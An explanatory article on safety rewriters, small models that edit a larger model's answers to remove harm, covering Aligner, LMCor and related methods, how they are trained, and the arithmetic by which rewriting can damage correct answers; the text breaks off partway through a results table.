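# What is lost when a small safety model rewrites a larger model's answers

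## What a safety rewriter is and where it sits

A safety rewriter is a language model that edits another language model's answers, aiming to remove what is harmful and keep everything else. The model that writes the first answer, which *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the upstream model, is usually much larger than the rewriter. The rewriter takes the user's question and the first answer and writes a new answer, which is the only one the user sees.

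Besides rewriters, developers have two other common ways of keeping harmful text from users. A filter is a classifier that scores text for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold, but it cannot edit the text. Intrinsic alignment means training the upstream model to give safe answers, so that they don't need editing. The usual methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A product can combine a rewriter with both a filter and intrinsic alignment.

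### One question, four systems

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compares blocking with rewriting and includes some of the text that went through the systems tested. One test prompt, which reads like an advert, asks whether the reader is looking for "fetish dating, BDSM dating apps or kinky chat app", mentions paid premium features and promises suggestions. Dating apps for adults are legal, but annotators rated the prompt High for sexual content, the top of a four-step scale, and many companies would not want their chatbot to answer it frankly.

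The upstream model alone (GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 in this study) answers it frankly. The answer names several platforms, including FetLife, KinkD and Feeld, outlines what their paid features offer, and suggests where to start depending on whether the user wants community events or swipe-style dating. Annotators gave this answer the highest mark for relevance and rated it High for sexual content.

The study's blocking filter, Microsoft's commercial moderation service Azure AI Content Safety, flagged the answer. With that filter in place, the user receives a stock policy notice and none of the advice. Some products also screen the question with a filter in front of the upstream model. Given the annotators' rating, a filter there would probably have stopped this prompt before the upstream model wrote anything.

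In selective rewriting, a flag sends the answer to a rewriter instead of ending the exchange. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, as the rewriter. Its version recommends platforms for people interested in "alternative lifestyles, personal growth, or community-based experiences" without naming any, but gives concrete advice on privacy, stating boundaries, checking identities and meeting in public places. The same filter then checks the new text, which is called re-screening. This rewrite passed, so the user sees it. If the filter had flagged it again, the system would have blocked it without trying another rewrite. Re-screening guarantees only that the filter does not flag the text, so harmful text that the filter misses still reaches the user.

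Human reviewers judged the rewrite safe and relevant, and the study counts it as a success. But Hu and colleagues point out that it omits the app names, the comparison of premium features and any explicit mention of BDSM. It therefore doesn't help a user who wanted to know which app to install.

The fourth system is always-on rewriting, in which every answer passes through the rewriter, flagged or not. Hu and colleagues did not test this layout, but on the dating question the same rewriter would have had the same material, so the user would presumably have received a similar answer. In their benchmark, which they had deliberately loaded with harmful prompts, the Azure filter flagged 120 of the 1,250 answers. An always-on system would also have rewritten the other 1,130.

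Ji and colleagues ran their rewriters this way, and one of their examples shows what can happen to an answer that contained nothing harmful. A user mentioned having put together a shelf with odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat, a model with 70 billion parameters, congratulated the user and offered help with any concerns about "stability or durability". The 13-billion-parameter rewriter copied the first three sentences word for word, then dropped the mention of stability and added an assurance that the shelf "will be sturdy and functional", which nothing in the user's message supported. The new answer ended with a very long sentence about helping people who are unsure about "achieving what they want achieved yet themselves". One example can't show how often this happens.

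### How a rewriter produces its text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generate it one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gemma 4 E2B, the small model used in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026), has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

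A rewriter works in exactly the same way, except that its input also contains the first answer. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, wrote the combined system as a formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | y₀, x)

Here x is the question, y₀ is a first answer from the upstream model p₀, and y is the final answer from the rewriter p_θ. The sum runs over every first answer the upstream model could give. Nobody can compute this sum, so the system draws one first answer and then one rewrite of it.

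The formula shows that the final text comes entirely from p_θ. The upstream model's answer affects it only as part of the small model's input. When a sentence comes through unchanged, as three did in the shelf example, the small model has generated each of its tokens again and happened to match the original. A number, a name or a "not" can therefore change at any step, even in a passage that the rewriter had no reason to change.

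### Why developers want a separate layer

The simplest reason to use a rewriter is that a company often cannot retrain the model it builds on. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, and a rewriter can work with that text alone.

Safety rules also change over time and differ from place to place. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note that what counts as a risk depends on the culture, regulation and politics of the people a system serves. Retraining a small rewriter for a new rule takes far less work than retraining a large model. A rewriter can also serve many models. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that ordinary alignment makes developers repeat the work for every model and every criterion. Ji and colleagues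 trained each of their rewriters once and placed it behind 11 upstream models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they could not see.

The alignment tax is the ability that a model loses when developers train it to be safe. Campbell and colleagues write that safety training can interfere with skills such as mathematics or the use of software tools, and that avoiding this often requires carefully choosing how much of each kind of training data to include. A separate rewriter leaves the upstream model's weights alone, so the upstream model loses no ability. But the user receives the rewriter's text, so anything the rewriter gets wrong or leaves out is also a loss due to safety, and nothing in the design ensures that this loss is smaller than the alignment tax it replaces.

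These reasons do not always go together. Campbell and colleagues' own system attaches small sets of extra weights, known as adapters, to the upstream model instead of using an external one. One adapter identifies which of six kinds of harm an answer contains, and another, specific to that harm, writes the correction. The editor therefore has nearly all of the upstream model's ability and need not process the whole conversation from the start. But the developer must have the upstream model's weights, and much of the speed advantage disappears if the adapters check a different model's answers.

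### Where the idea came from

In 2022, Welleck and colleagues had the main elements of a safety rewriter: a fixed generator, a separate and possibly much smaller corrector, and a safety task among their tests. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, to make text less toxic. They then applied it to everything that GPT-3, with roughly 175 billion parameters, wrote in response to their test prompts. The score on their toxicity measure fell from 0.182 for GPT-3 alone to 0.025 with the corrector.

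Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) introduced LMCor, a rewriter unrelated to safety, in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*. They drew five drafts of each output from a large model and trained a 250-million-parameter model to merge and edit them. The large model was Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM for three tasks and a 2.9-billion-parameter model for the fourth, translation. The table also gives the small model's scores when it was trained on each task without drafts. All the measures compare the output with human references, and higher is better.

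| Task and measure | Large model alone | Small model alone | Large model with LMCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions from data (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

LMCor beat the large model on all four tasks. The middle column makes this less impressive, because the small model beat the large one on three of the tasks even without the large model's drafts, and on summaries the drafts made the small model slightly worse. The small model had been trained on tens of thousands of examples or more of each task, while the large one was given between one and five in its prompt.

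Aligner brought the approach to general chatbot safety in 2024. Ji and colleagues trained rewriters of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on questions, answers and corrected answers, then compared each rewrite with the original. On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's rewrites of GPT-4's answers won more often than they lost, by 26.9% of comparisons for harmlessness and 17.5% for helpfulness. The rewrites were more helpful because GPT-4 often refused in a single line and the rewriter added an explanation. In the same year, Ngweta and colleagues added "inspectors", classifiers that determine when a rewriter should act, which is an early form of selective rewriting.

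LMCor and Aligner are now dated, as are the upstream models they corrected, but work on correction models has continued. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) compared five of them on common benchmarks, and Campbell and colleagues published their adapters in September 2026. Their tests show why it is hard to find out from this literature what rewriting loses. Automated judges compared each correction with the original answer on the relevant kind of harm, and Campbell and colleagues concede that a correction that does well on that one dimension might no longer be relevant to the prompt.

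### What a weaker writer can lose

A company that uses a rewriter pays for the strongest model it can get, then has a weaker one produce the final answer. Ji and colleagues argue that this can work because improving an existing answer is easier than producing one, so the rewriter can concentrate on values and needs much less capacity. That is plausible for a rude tone or an obvious incitement to violence. It is less plausible for a passage of chemistry or tax law, where a small model may be unable to identify which clause the rest depends on.

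LMCor gave an early hint that a small corrector can make a larger model's output worse. Vernikos and colleagues used the same grammar corrector, without retraining it, on PaLM models of other sizes. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 48.6 to 61.9 but lowered the 540-billion-parameter model's score from 65.4 to 65.2, and to 63.6 when it saw only one draft, as a safety rewriter normally does. This is a single task, and the corrector had never trained on the largest model's drafts. But the test measured grammar correction, the corrector's own task, whereas a safety rewriter trains mainly on what makes an answer acceptable and must also reproduce answers on every other subject.

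Whether a rewrite is a loss depends on what the user would otherwise have seen. The vague dating advice is worse than the upstream model's answer but better than a policy notice. With selective rewriting, the user would often have seen the notice, whereas an always-on rewriter mostly changes answers that could have been shown as they were.

Accuracy is the most serious loss. The damage rate is the share of correct answers that rewriting makes wrong, and the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. When the upstream model is good, the damage rate applies to many more answers than the repair rate. If the model is right 95 times in 100, repairing 60% of the errors gains three correct answers, while damaging 4% of the correct ones loses nearly four.

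A rewrite can be less fluent even when all its facts are right, as the last sentence of the shelf answer shows. It can also read smoothly but lose detail, as happened with the dating apps. Researchers track this second kind of loss by measuring content preservation, which is how much of the first answer's meaning the rewrite keeps. In the extreme case, the rewrite is a covert refusal, which looks like an answer but in substance declines the request.

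A rewriter also delays the answer. It needs the upstream model's whole answer as input, so it cannot start until that model has finished. Chatbots usually show words as they generate them, but a system that re-screens the rewrite must hold all of it back until the filter has checked it, so the user sees no text while both models run.

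## How a small model learns to copy and correct

A developer trains a safety rewriter by giving a small model many answers paired with corrected versions and adjusting its weights until it can produce such corrections itself. The training must also teach it to leave good text unchanged. Aligner's method is the best documented, and most later rewriters either follow it or deliberately depart from it.

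### Questions, answers and corrections

Aligner's training examples are triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions from public datasets and from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answered them, and filtering left 57,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then corrected the answers, and about 50,000 triples went into training.

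The two AI editors were prompted to change as little as possible, use no outside information and leave harmless answers alone. The prompt's only worked example changes much more. In it, a user wants to embarrass someone who embarrassed them, and the original answer suggests messing with the person's things and telling others about their flaws. The edited version keeps the idea that revenge feeds a cycle, but none of the original sentences. The human annotators worked in two stages, first writing a harmless answer and then a correction that was also meant to be helpful.

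During training, the rewriter's input is an instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless, followed by the question x and the original answer yₒ. The target is the correction y_c. Training minimises this loss:

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | yₒ, x)]

Here μ_φ is the rewriter with weights φ, and E is the average over all triples. The log probability of a correction is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If the rewriter gives the right next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss, compared with 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input, and Ji and colleagues write that it takes a one-line code change.

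Where a correction repeats the original, the rewriter can lower the loss by copying, so training on one objective teaches it both to copy and to correct. But the loss weights all tokens equally. If the rewriter gives the correct token the same probability in each case, a missed "not" or dosage digit adds no more to the loss than a missed comma.

Ji and colleagues derive this loss from the formula for the combined system. That formula is a sum of positive terms, which is at least as large as any one of them, so

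−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c | yₒ, x) − log π_θ(yₒ | x)

where π′ is the combined system and π_θ the upstream model. The last term does not depend on φ, so training can ignore it, and the developer never needs the upstream model's weights. The term can still be very large. If an upstream model would hardly ever write yₒ, lowering the loss guarantees little about that model's rewritten answers.

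### Learning to copy first

Ji and colleagues begin with a warm-up stage that teaches the rewriter to copy, using triples in which the "correction" is identical to the original answer. They then train it on real corrections so that it learns where to change the answer. They tried using 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data for the warm-up and found that it improved the final rewriter, most of all with 10,000 or more copying examples. They add that finding the right amount takes further training runs.

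Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found a smaller effect with *MetaAligner*, a set of rewriters whose goals a developer can set in the prompt. Their training also began with a copying warm-up, and leaving it out lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average win rate by 0.8 points on one dataset and 0.5 on another. Both teams scored the finished rewrites for qualities such as helpfulness but did not count copying errors, so there is little direct evidence that a warm-up protects facts.

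Some training sets contain no edited answers. Campbell and colleagues took questions that had both an unsafe and a safe answer in public datasets, and used the safe answer as the "correction" of the unsafe one. Yang and colleagues likewise used pairs of separate answers to the same question. The two answers in such a pair may share no sentence, example or fact. A rewriter trained on these pairs learns to write a more acceptable answer to the question, but is not rewarded for keeping what the first answer got right.

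### Why editing should need less capacity

Ngweta and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. They describe a language model by a vector of scores, from which it draws its answer:

φ(x) = f(x) + Σ θₖTₖ(x)

(This φ is unrelated to the weights above.) The function f(x) is the content of the answer, each Tₖ(x) is a style such as politeness, and θₖ is how strongly the model tends towards that style. Learning f is hard because it requires memorising knowledge, whereas the styles are simple. A rewriter for style k receives φ(x) and must produce φ(x) + Tₖ(x), so it only needs to learn Tₖ. In a simulation where each input was 100 numbers and each style was a fixed shift, 500 examples were enough to learn the shift but far too few to learn the whole function.

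The argument works if safety is a matter of style, as when an answer is helpful but rude, but it fits badly when the harm lies in the content, as with instructions for making a poison, because removing the harm then means changing f. The model also makes rewriting look easier than it is. Its rewriter adds something to φ(x) and so keeps the content by construction, while a real rewriter has to generate all the content again as text.

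In Ngweta and colleagues' tests, small rewriters were better at changing an answer's style than at correcting its content. The team trained separate rewriters for ethics, helpfulness and factual accuracy, in four sizes from GPT-2 Large to the roughly 3-billion-parameter Phi-2. GPT-4 then compared the rewrites with the original answers from Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters. It preferred the ethical rewrites in 61% to 73% of cases and the helpful ones in 71% to 82%. It preferred the factual rewrites in only 39% to 50%, so even the best factual rewriter did no better than the original answers. The team concludes that correcting invented facts may need more powerful rewriters.

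LMCor, the grammar corrector, gives some evidence that editing is easier to learn than answering. Vernikos and colleagues found that with only 1,000 training examples, a small model that saw the large model's drafts scored about 15 points higher than the same model without them, but still lower than the large model alone. The small model matched the large one at 10,000 examples and surpassed it only with more.

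Small rewriters have more trouble with mathematics. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, a follow-up from the same institute as Aligner, write that on tasks needing real ability, Aligner depends heavily on how capable the rewriter is. In their alternative, the rewriter corrects one sentence at a time, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. On competition mathematics with Llama3-70B-Instruct upstream, a 2-billion-parameter rewriter used this way improved results as much as a 70-billion-parameter rewriter that worked on whole answers. A small rewriter was enough because the upstream model still did most of the reasoning. Lou and colleagues concede that their small rewriters still have trouble with very difficult inputs unlike the training data.

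### When the upstream model is better than its correctors

GPT-4 wrote 43.19% of Aligner's corrections, human annotators 27.10% and Llama2-70B-Chat 6.69%. The remaining 23% or so may be answers that Ji and colleagues left unchanged because they already met the editing principles.

When the upstream model is weak, part of the improvement comes from what the rewriter learned from GPT-4. When GPT-4 is the upstream model, this advantage disappears, because the rewriter learned from GPT-4, people and a weaker model, and is far weaker than GPT-4. It can still apply the policy in the editors' instructions. An editor who knows less than the author can apply a rule against insults or add an explanation to a curt refusal, but may not know which caveat in a medical answer matters.

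Ji and colleagues' score distributions fit this account. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were already safer on average than the corrections in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter rewriter made these answers more helpful but left their harmlessness scores roughly unchanged. It improved both the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training.

The original answers matter as much as the corrections. All of them came from models with at most 33 billion parameters, so the triples contain no correction of an answer by a model as strong as GPT-4. Upstream models are much better now, so a developer who reused these triples today would train the rewriter mostly on mistakes that the upstream model no longer makes, and on few of the subtle mistakes it makes now.

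### How the rewriter settles how much to change

Ji and colleagues also examined the activations inside a rewriter built on Llama2-7B. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a token. The researchers recorded them when the question and original answer were followed by a copy of that answer, and again when they were followed by the rewriter's correction. The main direction in which the two sets of activations differ is a vector that separates correcting from copying.

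Ji and colleagues used this vector to scan each layer during the first 20 tokens of two rewrites, one heavily edited and one nearly copied. The two scans differed mainly in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers determine how much to change, based on the quality of the original, and that the middle and late layers make the changes. They see this as a reason why a small model is enough.

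A second experiment tested whether the vector controls editing. The researchers added multiples of it to the activations and measured the result with the Levenshtein ratio, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the rewrite, divided by the length of the original. An exact copy scores zero. As the multiple rose, the rewriter went from copying to editing far more than usual, and the average ratio rose almost linearly (R² ≈ 0.93).

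Lou and colleagues repeated both experiments on a mathematics rewriter and again found a nearly linear result. They attributed the larger number of layers involved in determining the corrections to the difficulty of locating mathematical errors.

A developer could use such a vector to make a rewriter more cautious about changing text, without retraining it. The steering result is good evidence that the vector has this effect, but the finding about early layers rests on only two displayed examples. The Levenshtein ratio only counts changed tokens, so deleting a threat scores the same as deleting a warning of the same length. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more cautious rewriter keeps the facts and still removes the harm.

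### One rewriter for many models

Without retraining between models, all three sizes of Aligner made the answers of all 11 upstream models more harmless on average. This is a weaker test of transfer than it appears, because six of the 11 had written original answers for the training set. Of the other five, Llama2-70B-Chat is a larger version of two of those six and had written some of the corrections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, also among the five, came from outside the open-model families.

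Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, object to the design itself because it gives the rewriter a second way to fail. Like any model, a rewriter can receive a question unlike those in its training data, but it can also receive an unfamiliar first answer. They trained their own Aligners, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, using the rejected answer in each pair as the original and the preferred one as the correction.

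The table shows how often a judge model preferred each system's answer to the dataset's preferred answer, in percent and adjusted for length. The upstream models had been trained with either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The Llama models' answers went through the 1-billion-parameter Aligner, and the Qwen models' answers went through the 3-billion-parameter one.

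| Upstream model | Helpfulness, alone | Helpfulness, with Aligner | Harmlessness, alone | Harmlessness, with Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 57.7 | 47.8 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 69.9 | 52.1 | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 14B, supervised | 57.3 | 57.5 | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 14B, DPO | 72.1 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 66.4 |

The better upstream models lost the most when their answers were rewritten. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rewriter's training on rejected answers, whereas in use it received the upstream model's own answers, which were often good. A 1-billion-parameter DPO model that answered the questions by itself scored 57.4 for helpfulness. An 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored only 52.1 when a 1-billion-parameter rewriter revised its answers, even though the rewriter had much better answers to work from.

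These figures come from a team proposing a rival method, the Residual Alignment Model, which combines the two models' token probabilities instead of rewriting finished text. The team's Aligners also started at a disadvantage to Ji and colleagues' originals, because their training pairs consisted of separate answers and the answer to be rewritten was always the worse one. The data therefore contained no examples in which the right edit was to change nothing. The results are good evidence that a rewriter with the wrong training data can lower a strong model's answers to the rewriter's own level, but poor evidence against Ji and colleagues' particular rewriters.

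Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of the same pattern across ten upstream models. Their smallest rewriter, with 1.1 billion parameters, raised Llama2-7B-Chat's win rate for harmlessness by 10 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 1.4. It lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's by 3.8 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version raised it by 19. One rewriter can run behind any model that outputs text, but whether it helps depends on its size and on how good the upstream model already is, so a developer has to test each pairing.

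### Specialists, adjustable goals and plain prompts

Ngweta and colleagues train a separate rewriter for each criterion. For each one, Falcon-40B generated over 100,000 triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Its prompt contained a few written principles and five examples, one of which leaves a correct answer ("Blue", to a question about the sky) unchanged. The team used the same triples to train classifiers, called inspectors, to tell original answers from corrected ones. In use, the inspectors score each answer between 0 and 1. An answer that scores under 0.5 goes to the matching rewriter, and the inspectors score the result again before the next rewriter runs.

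Successive rewriters can undo each other's work. In the team's simulation, two conflicting styles never both reached the required score within five rounds. With the real rewriters, the first rewrite usually raised the other scores too, but the inspectors were trained on the same synthetic data as the rewriters, so they were not independent. Coverage was a clearer limit, since on a benchmark with 14 kinds of harm, the specialists did well on the four covered in their training and less well on the rest.

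MetaAligner instead puts the criteria in the prompt. Its training data record which of two answers is better on each of several objectives. If the first is more helpful and the second more honest, the pair yields one example that turns the second answer into the first, with an instruction to be more helpful, and another that does the reverse, with an instruction to be more honest. The rewriter learns to edit towards whatever objectives the prompt names. Yang and colleagues then added six objectives to the prompt that were absent from training. The 7-billion-parameter version improved by 25 points on being specific and by 14.5 on being factual, but the 1.1-billion-parameter version improved little on most of the six. Adding fairness made the larger rewriters' answers less readable and less factual.

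Aligner also responds to instructions after training, but more to some than to others. When Ji and colleagues told it to put empathy first, its rewrites of GPT-4's answers beat its ordinary rewrites by 18 percentage points in comparisons. The margin was 22 points for helpfulness and 0.2 points for harmlessness.

The simplest variant uses no special training. A developer prompts a general chat model to make the edit. Campbell and colleagues built their correctors by training IBM's open Granite models, and compared them with Granite models that had not had this training. The two groups removed harm about equally well.

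*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), the most recent test of a prompted rewriter, measured usability rather than safety. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote AI agents' reports on their work, and the share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 36% overall, from 72% to 47% for Claude Opus 5, and from 25% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rewriter can evidently improve the text of some very strong models. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also received the record of the agent's work, so it could look up a missing name or clarify a vague reference. A safety rewriter normally has only the question and the answer, so it cannot look up missing details this way.

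### What a change requires

The designs differ most in what a developer must redo when something around the rewriter changes.

| Design | New upstream model | New filter | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained rewriter (Ji and colleagues) | Retest; add new triples if results fall | The design has none | Write new corrections and retrain |
| Specialists (Ngweta and colleagues) | Retest rewriters and inspectors | Retrain the inspectors | Write new principles and examples, generate triples, train a rewriter and an inspector |
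| Adapters (Campbell and colleagues) | Retrain adapters and router, or lose the speed advantage | Retrain the router | Train an adapter for the new harm and retrain the router |
| Adjustable goals (Yang and colleagues) | Retest, above all with a stronger model | The design has none | Edit the description; retrain if the rewriter follows it poorly |
| Prompted rewriter | Retest | The design has none | Edit the prompt and retest |

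A developer can also put a filter in front of any of these rewriters. Replacing the filter requires no retraining, but it changes which answers the rewriter receives. A stricter filter also sends it milder answers, many of which need little or no editing. A rewriter like Campbell and colleagues', whose training pairs all began with an unsafe answer, was not trained on answers like these.

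## When rewriting makes correct answers wrong

A rewriter placed behind a strong model can make the final answers more or less accurate than the originals. The effect depends on how accurate the strong model is, how many of its answers the system rewrites, and how often a rewrite makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

### The arithmetic of damage and repair

Take a set of questions whose answers someone can mark right or wrong. Let a be the share that the upstream model gets right, r the share of answers that the system rewrites, d the damage rate and f the repair rate. Suppose for now that the system is as likely to rewrite a right answer as a wrong one. Right answers that go to the rewriter then make up a share ar of the total, and spoiling a fraction d of them costs ard. Wrong answers that go to it make up (1 − a)r, and fixing a fraction f of them gains (1 − a)rf. Final accuracy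 is therefore

a′ = a − r[ad − (1 − a)f]

The rewriter breaks even when the bracket is zero, which happens when

f/d = a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is 1.5 for an upstream model that is right 60% of the time, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same rule for any extra model call that changes an existing answer, and notes that at 95% accuracy no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. Fixing every wrong answer would raise accuracy by only five percentage points.

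The next table uses invented rates for illustration. It assumes that the rewriter makes 2% of correct answers wrong and corrects 10% of wrong ones.

| Upstream accuracy | Every answer rewritten | 5% of answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.628 | 0.6014 |
| 0.95 | 0.936 | 0.9493 |
| 0.99 | 0.971 | 0.9891 |

In the middle row, the model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. The rewriter makes 19 of these wrong and corrects five of the 50 wrong answers, so the same rewriter that helps a weak model lowers a strong model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting only 5% of the answers reduces the loss to 0.07 points but cannot produce a gain, because r, the share of answers rewritten, scales the corrections and the new errors equally.

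At these rates, rewriting raises accuracy if the upstream accuracy is below f/(f + d), or 83%, and lowers it if the upstream accuracy is above that. If the system rewrote every answer repeatedly at the same rates, accuracy would settle at 83% from any starting point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses a similar model for language models that repeatedly revise their own answers. In its experiments, accuracy could rise above the level where it would otherwise settle if an outside check stopped the revision as soon as an answer was right.

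A safety rewriter also has to make some correct answers unusable, such as a working recipe for a poison. The damage rate therefore measures a loss only on questions that the product should answer.

### When the filter flags wrong answers more often

Selective rewriting can break the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally likely to reach the rewriter. If the system rewrites a share s of the right answers and a share t of the wrong ones, the formula becomes

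a′ = a − asd + (1 − a)tf

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for a system that checks claims about chemicals and materials. With the same invented rates, if a filter flags 5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones for rewriting, an upstream accuracy of 95% rises to 95.2%. Good selection can therefore make a harmful rewriter slightly useful.

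A safety filter looks for harmful content, though, and most errors are not harmful in that sense. It would not flag a wrong tax threshold, for example. It flags errors mainly when the error itself is dangerous, such as a wrong dose. Flagged answers may also be harder to rewrite than others, since many concern drugs, weapons or medicine. A developer who rewrites only flagged answers therefore has to measure d and f on those answers.

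A model may fail to fix an error even after a checker finds it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* separates the share of errors the checker catches from the share the model then repairs. If the checker supplies the correct reference value, the model can use it. If the checker only flags the error, the model has to try again from memory, and its chance of success is close to zero for a rare fact it never learned. A safety rewriter normally gets no reference value, and a small one has usually memorised fewer facts than the upstream model.

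### What paired counts reveal

Most studies report accuracy before and after a revision, which gives the net change but not the number of right answers that became wrong. Reitich illustrates this with an older published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 spoiled eight right answers if it fixed none of its nine wrong ones, and 17 if it fixed all nine, so the damage rate was between 4% and 9%. In another version of the test, the researchers let GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew were wrong, and the score rose to 195.

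Reitich ran his own tests on small open models. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 was right 83.8% of the time and Mistral 34.6%. He then had each model solve the problems again with the other's worked solution in its prompt, and recorded each answer before and after.

After reading solutions from Mistral, a weaker model, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral's bad solutions caused this drop even though Llama wrote the final answers itself.

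The reverse arrangement is closer to a safety rewriter, because the weaker model wrote the final answer after seeing the stronger model's solution. Mistral reached 85.2%, solving seven more problems than Llama had alone. A weak final writer therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy when it has a good draft to follow. But Mistral was told to solve the problem, while a safety rewriter is told to change whatever seems harmful. A short arithmetic solution is also easier to reproduce correctly than a page of medical advice. Reitich's counts compare Mistral's answers with its own earlier ones, so we cannot tell from them how many of Llama's right answers Mistral made wrong.

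Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short Python programs that it had written and that had passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, a damage rate of 7.8%. When its prompt also contained material from Mistral about the same task, it broke 100, or 28%. By the break-even rule, a reviser with the lower damage rate would reduce the accuracy of any upstream model that is right more than about 93% of the time, even if it fixed every error.

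### Strong models leave harder errors

The table of invented rates keeps the repair rate at 10% as the upstream model improves, but in practice the rate may fall. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) sorted the errors that models made on reasoning problems. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's, which more often involved faulty logic or setting the problem up wrongly. After three rounds of revising their own work, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and a Claude model 61%. DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and no more after that.

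The paper attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. Its comparison of three models, all now dated, is weak evidence for a general rule. But if the explanation is right, small rewriters would probably struggle to correct a strong model's answers, because the remaining errors are ones that even the strong model has trouble fixing. *RefineBench* (2025) found a related problem when proprietary reasoning models revised their own answers without being told what was wrong. Over five rounds, their scores changed by between −0.8% and +2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's main difficulty was identifying what needed correcting.

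When few answers are wrong to begin with, the effect of rewriting depends on the damage rate. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested models that repeatedly revised their own answers to mathematics and general reasoning questions. Revision helped or did no harm only where the damage rate was below about 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, while GPT-5's fell.

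### The size of the final writer

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (August 2026), Yang, Harris and colleagues directly tested what happens when a small model revises a larger one's work. (This is not the team behind MetaAligner.) Their system has a generator that writes a first draft, a critic that describes the draft's faults and a refiner that writes the final version. They changed the size of one model at a time and kept the other two at the largest size.

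The main experiment used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the size of the generator or the refiner changed. The gaps are in percentage points except in the last row, which uses GPT-4's ratings.

| Task | Examples | What counts | Gap across generator sizes | Gap across refiner sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a day of meetings | 500 | Plans that meet every constraint | 16.0 | 32.0 |
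| Summarising news | 500 | Reference highlights covered | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 320 | Cells filled in correctly | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up programs | 500 | Programs that are correct and faster | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Writing a missing story sentence | 500 | Rating of how well it fits | 2.8 | 5.6 |

In this table, the size of the refiner, which writes the final version, mattered more on every task than the size of the generator, which writes the draft. The critic's size mattered least. In a repeat with Gemma 3 models, however, generator size mattered more than refiner size on summaries, puzzles and programs.

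For a safety rewriter, the more important comparison is between the final version and the first draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues counted the combinations of task and refiner size in which the final version scored lower than the draft.

| Largest model | Combinations that scored below the draft | Largest refiner that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12 of 30 | 8 billion |
| Qwen3-14B | 9 of 30 | 4 billion |
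| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 30 | 4 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 of 20 | 4 billion |

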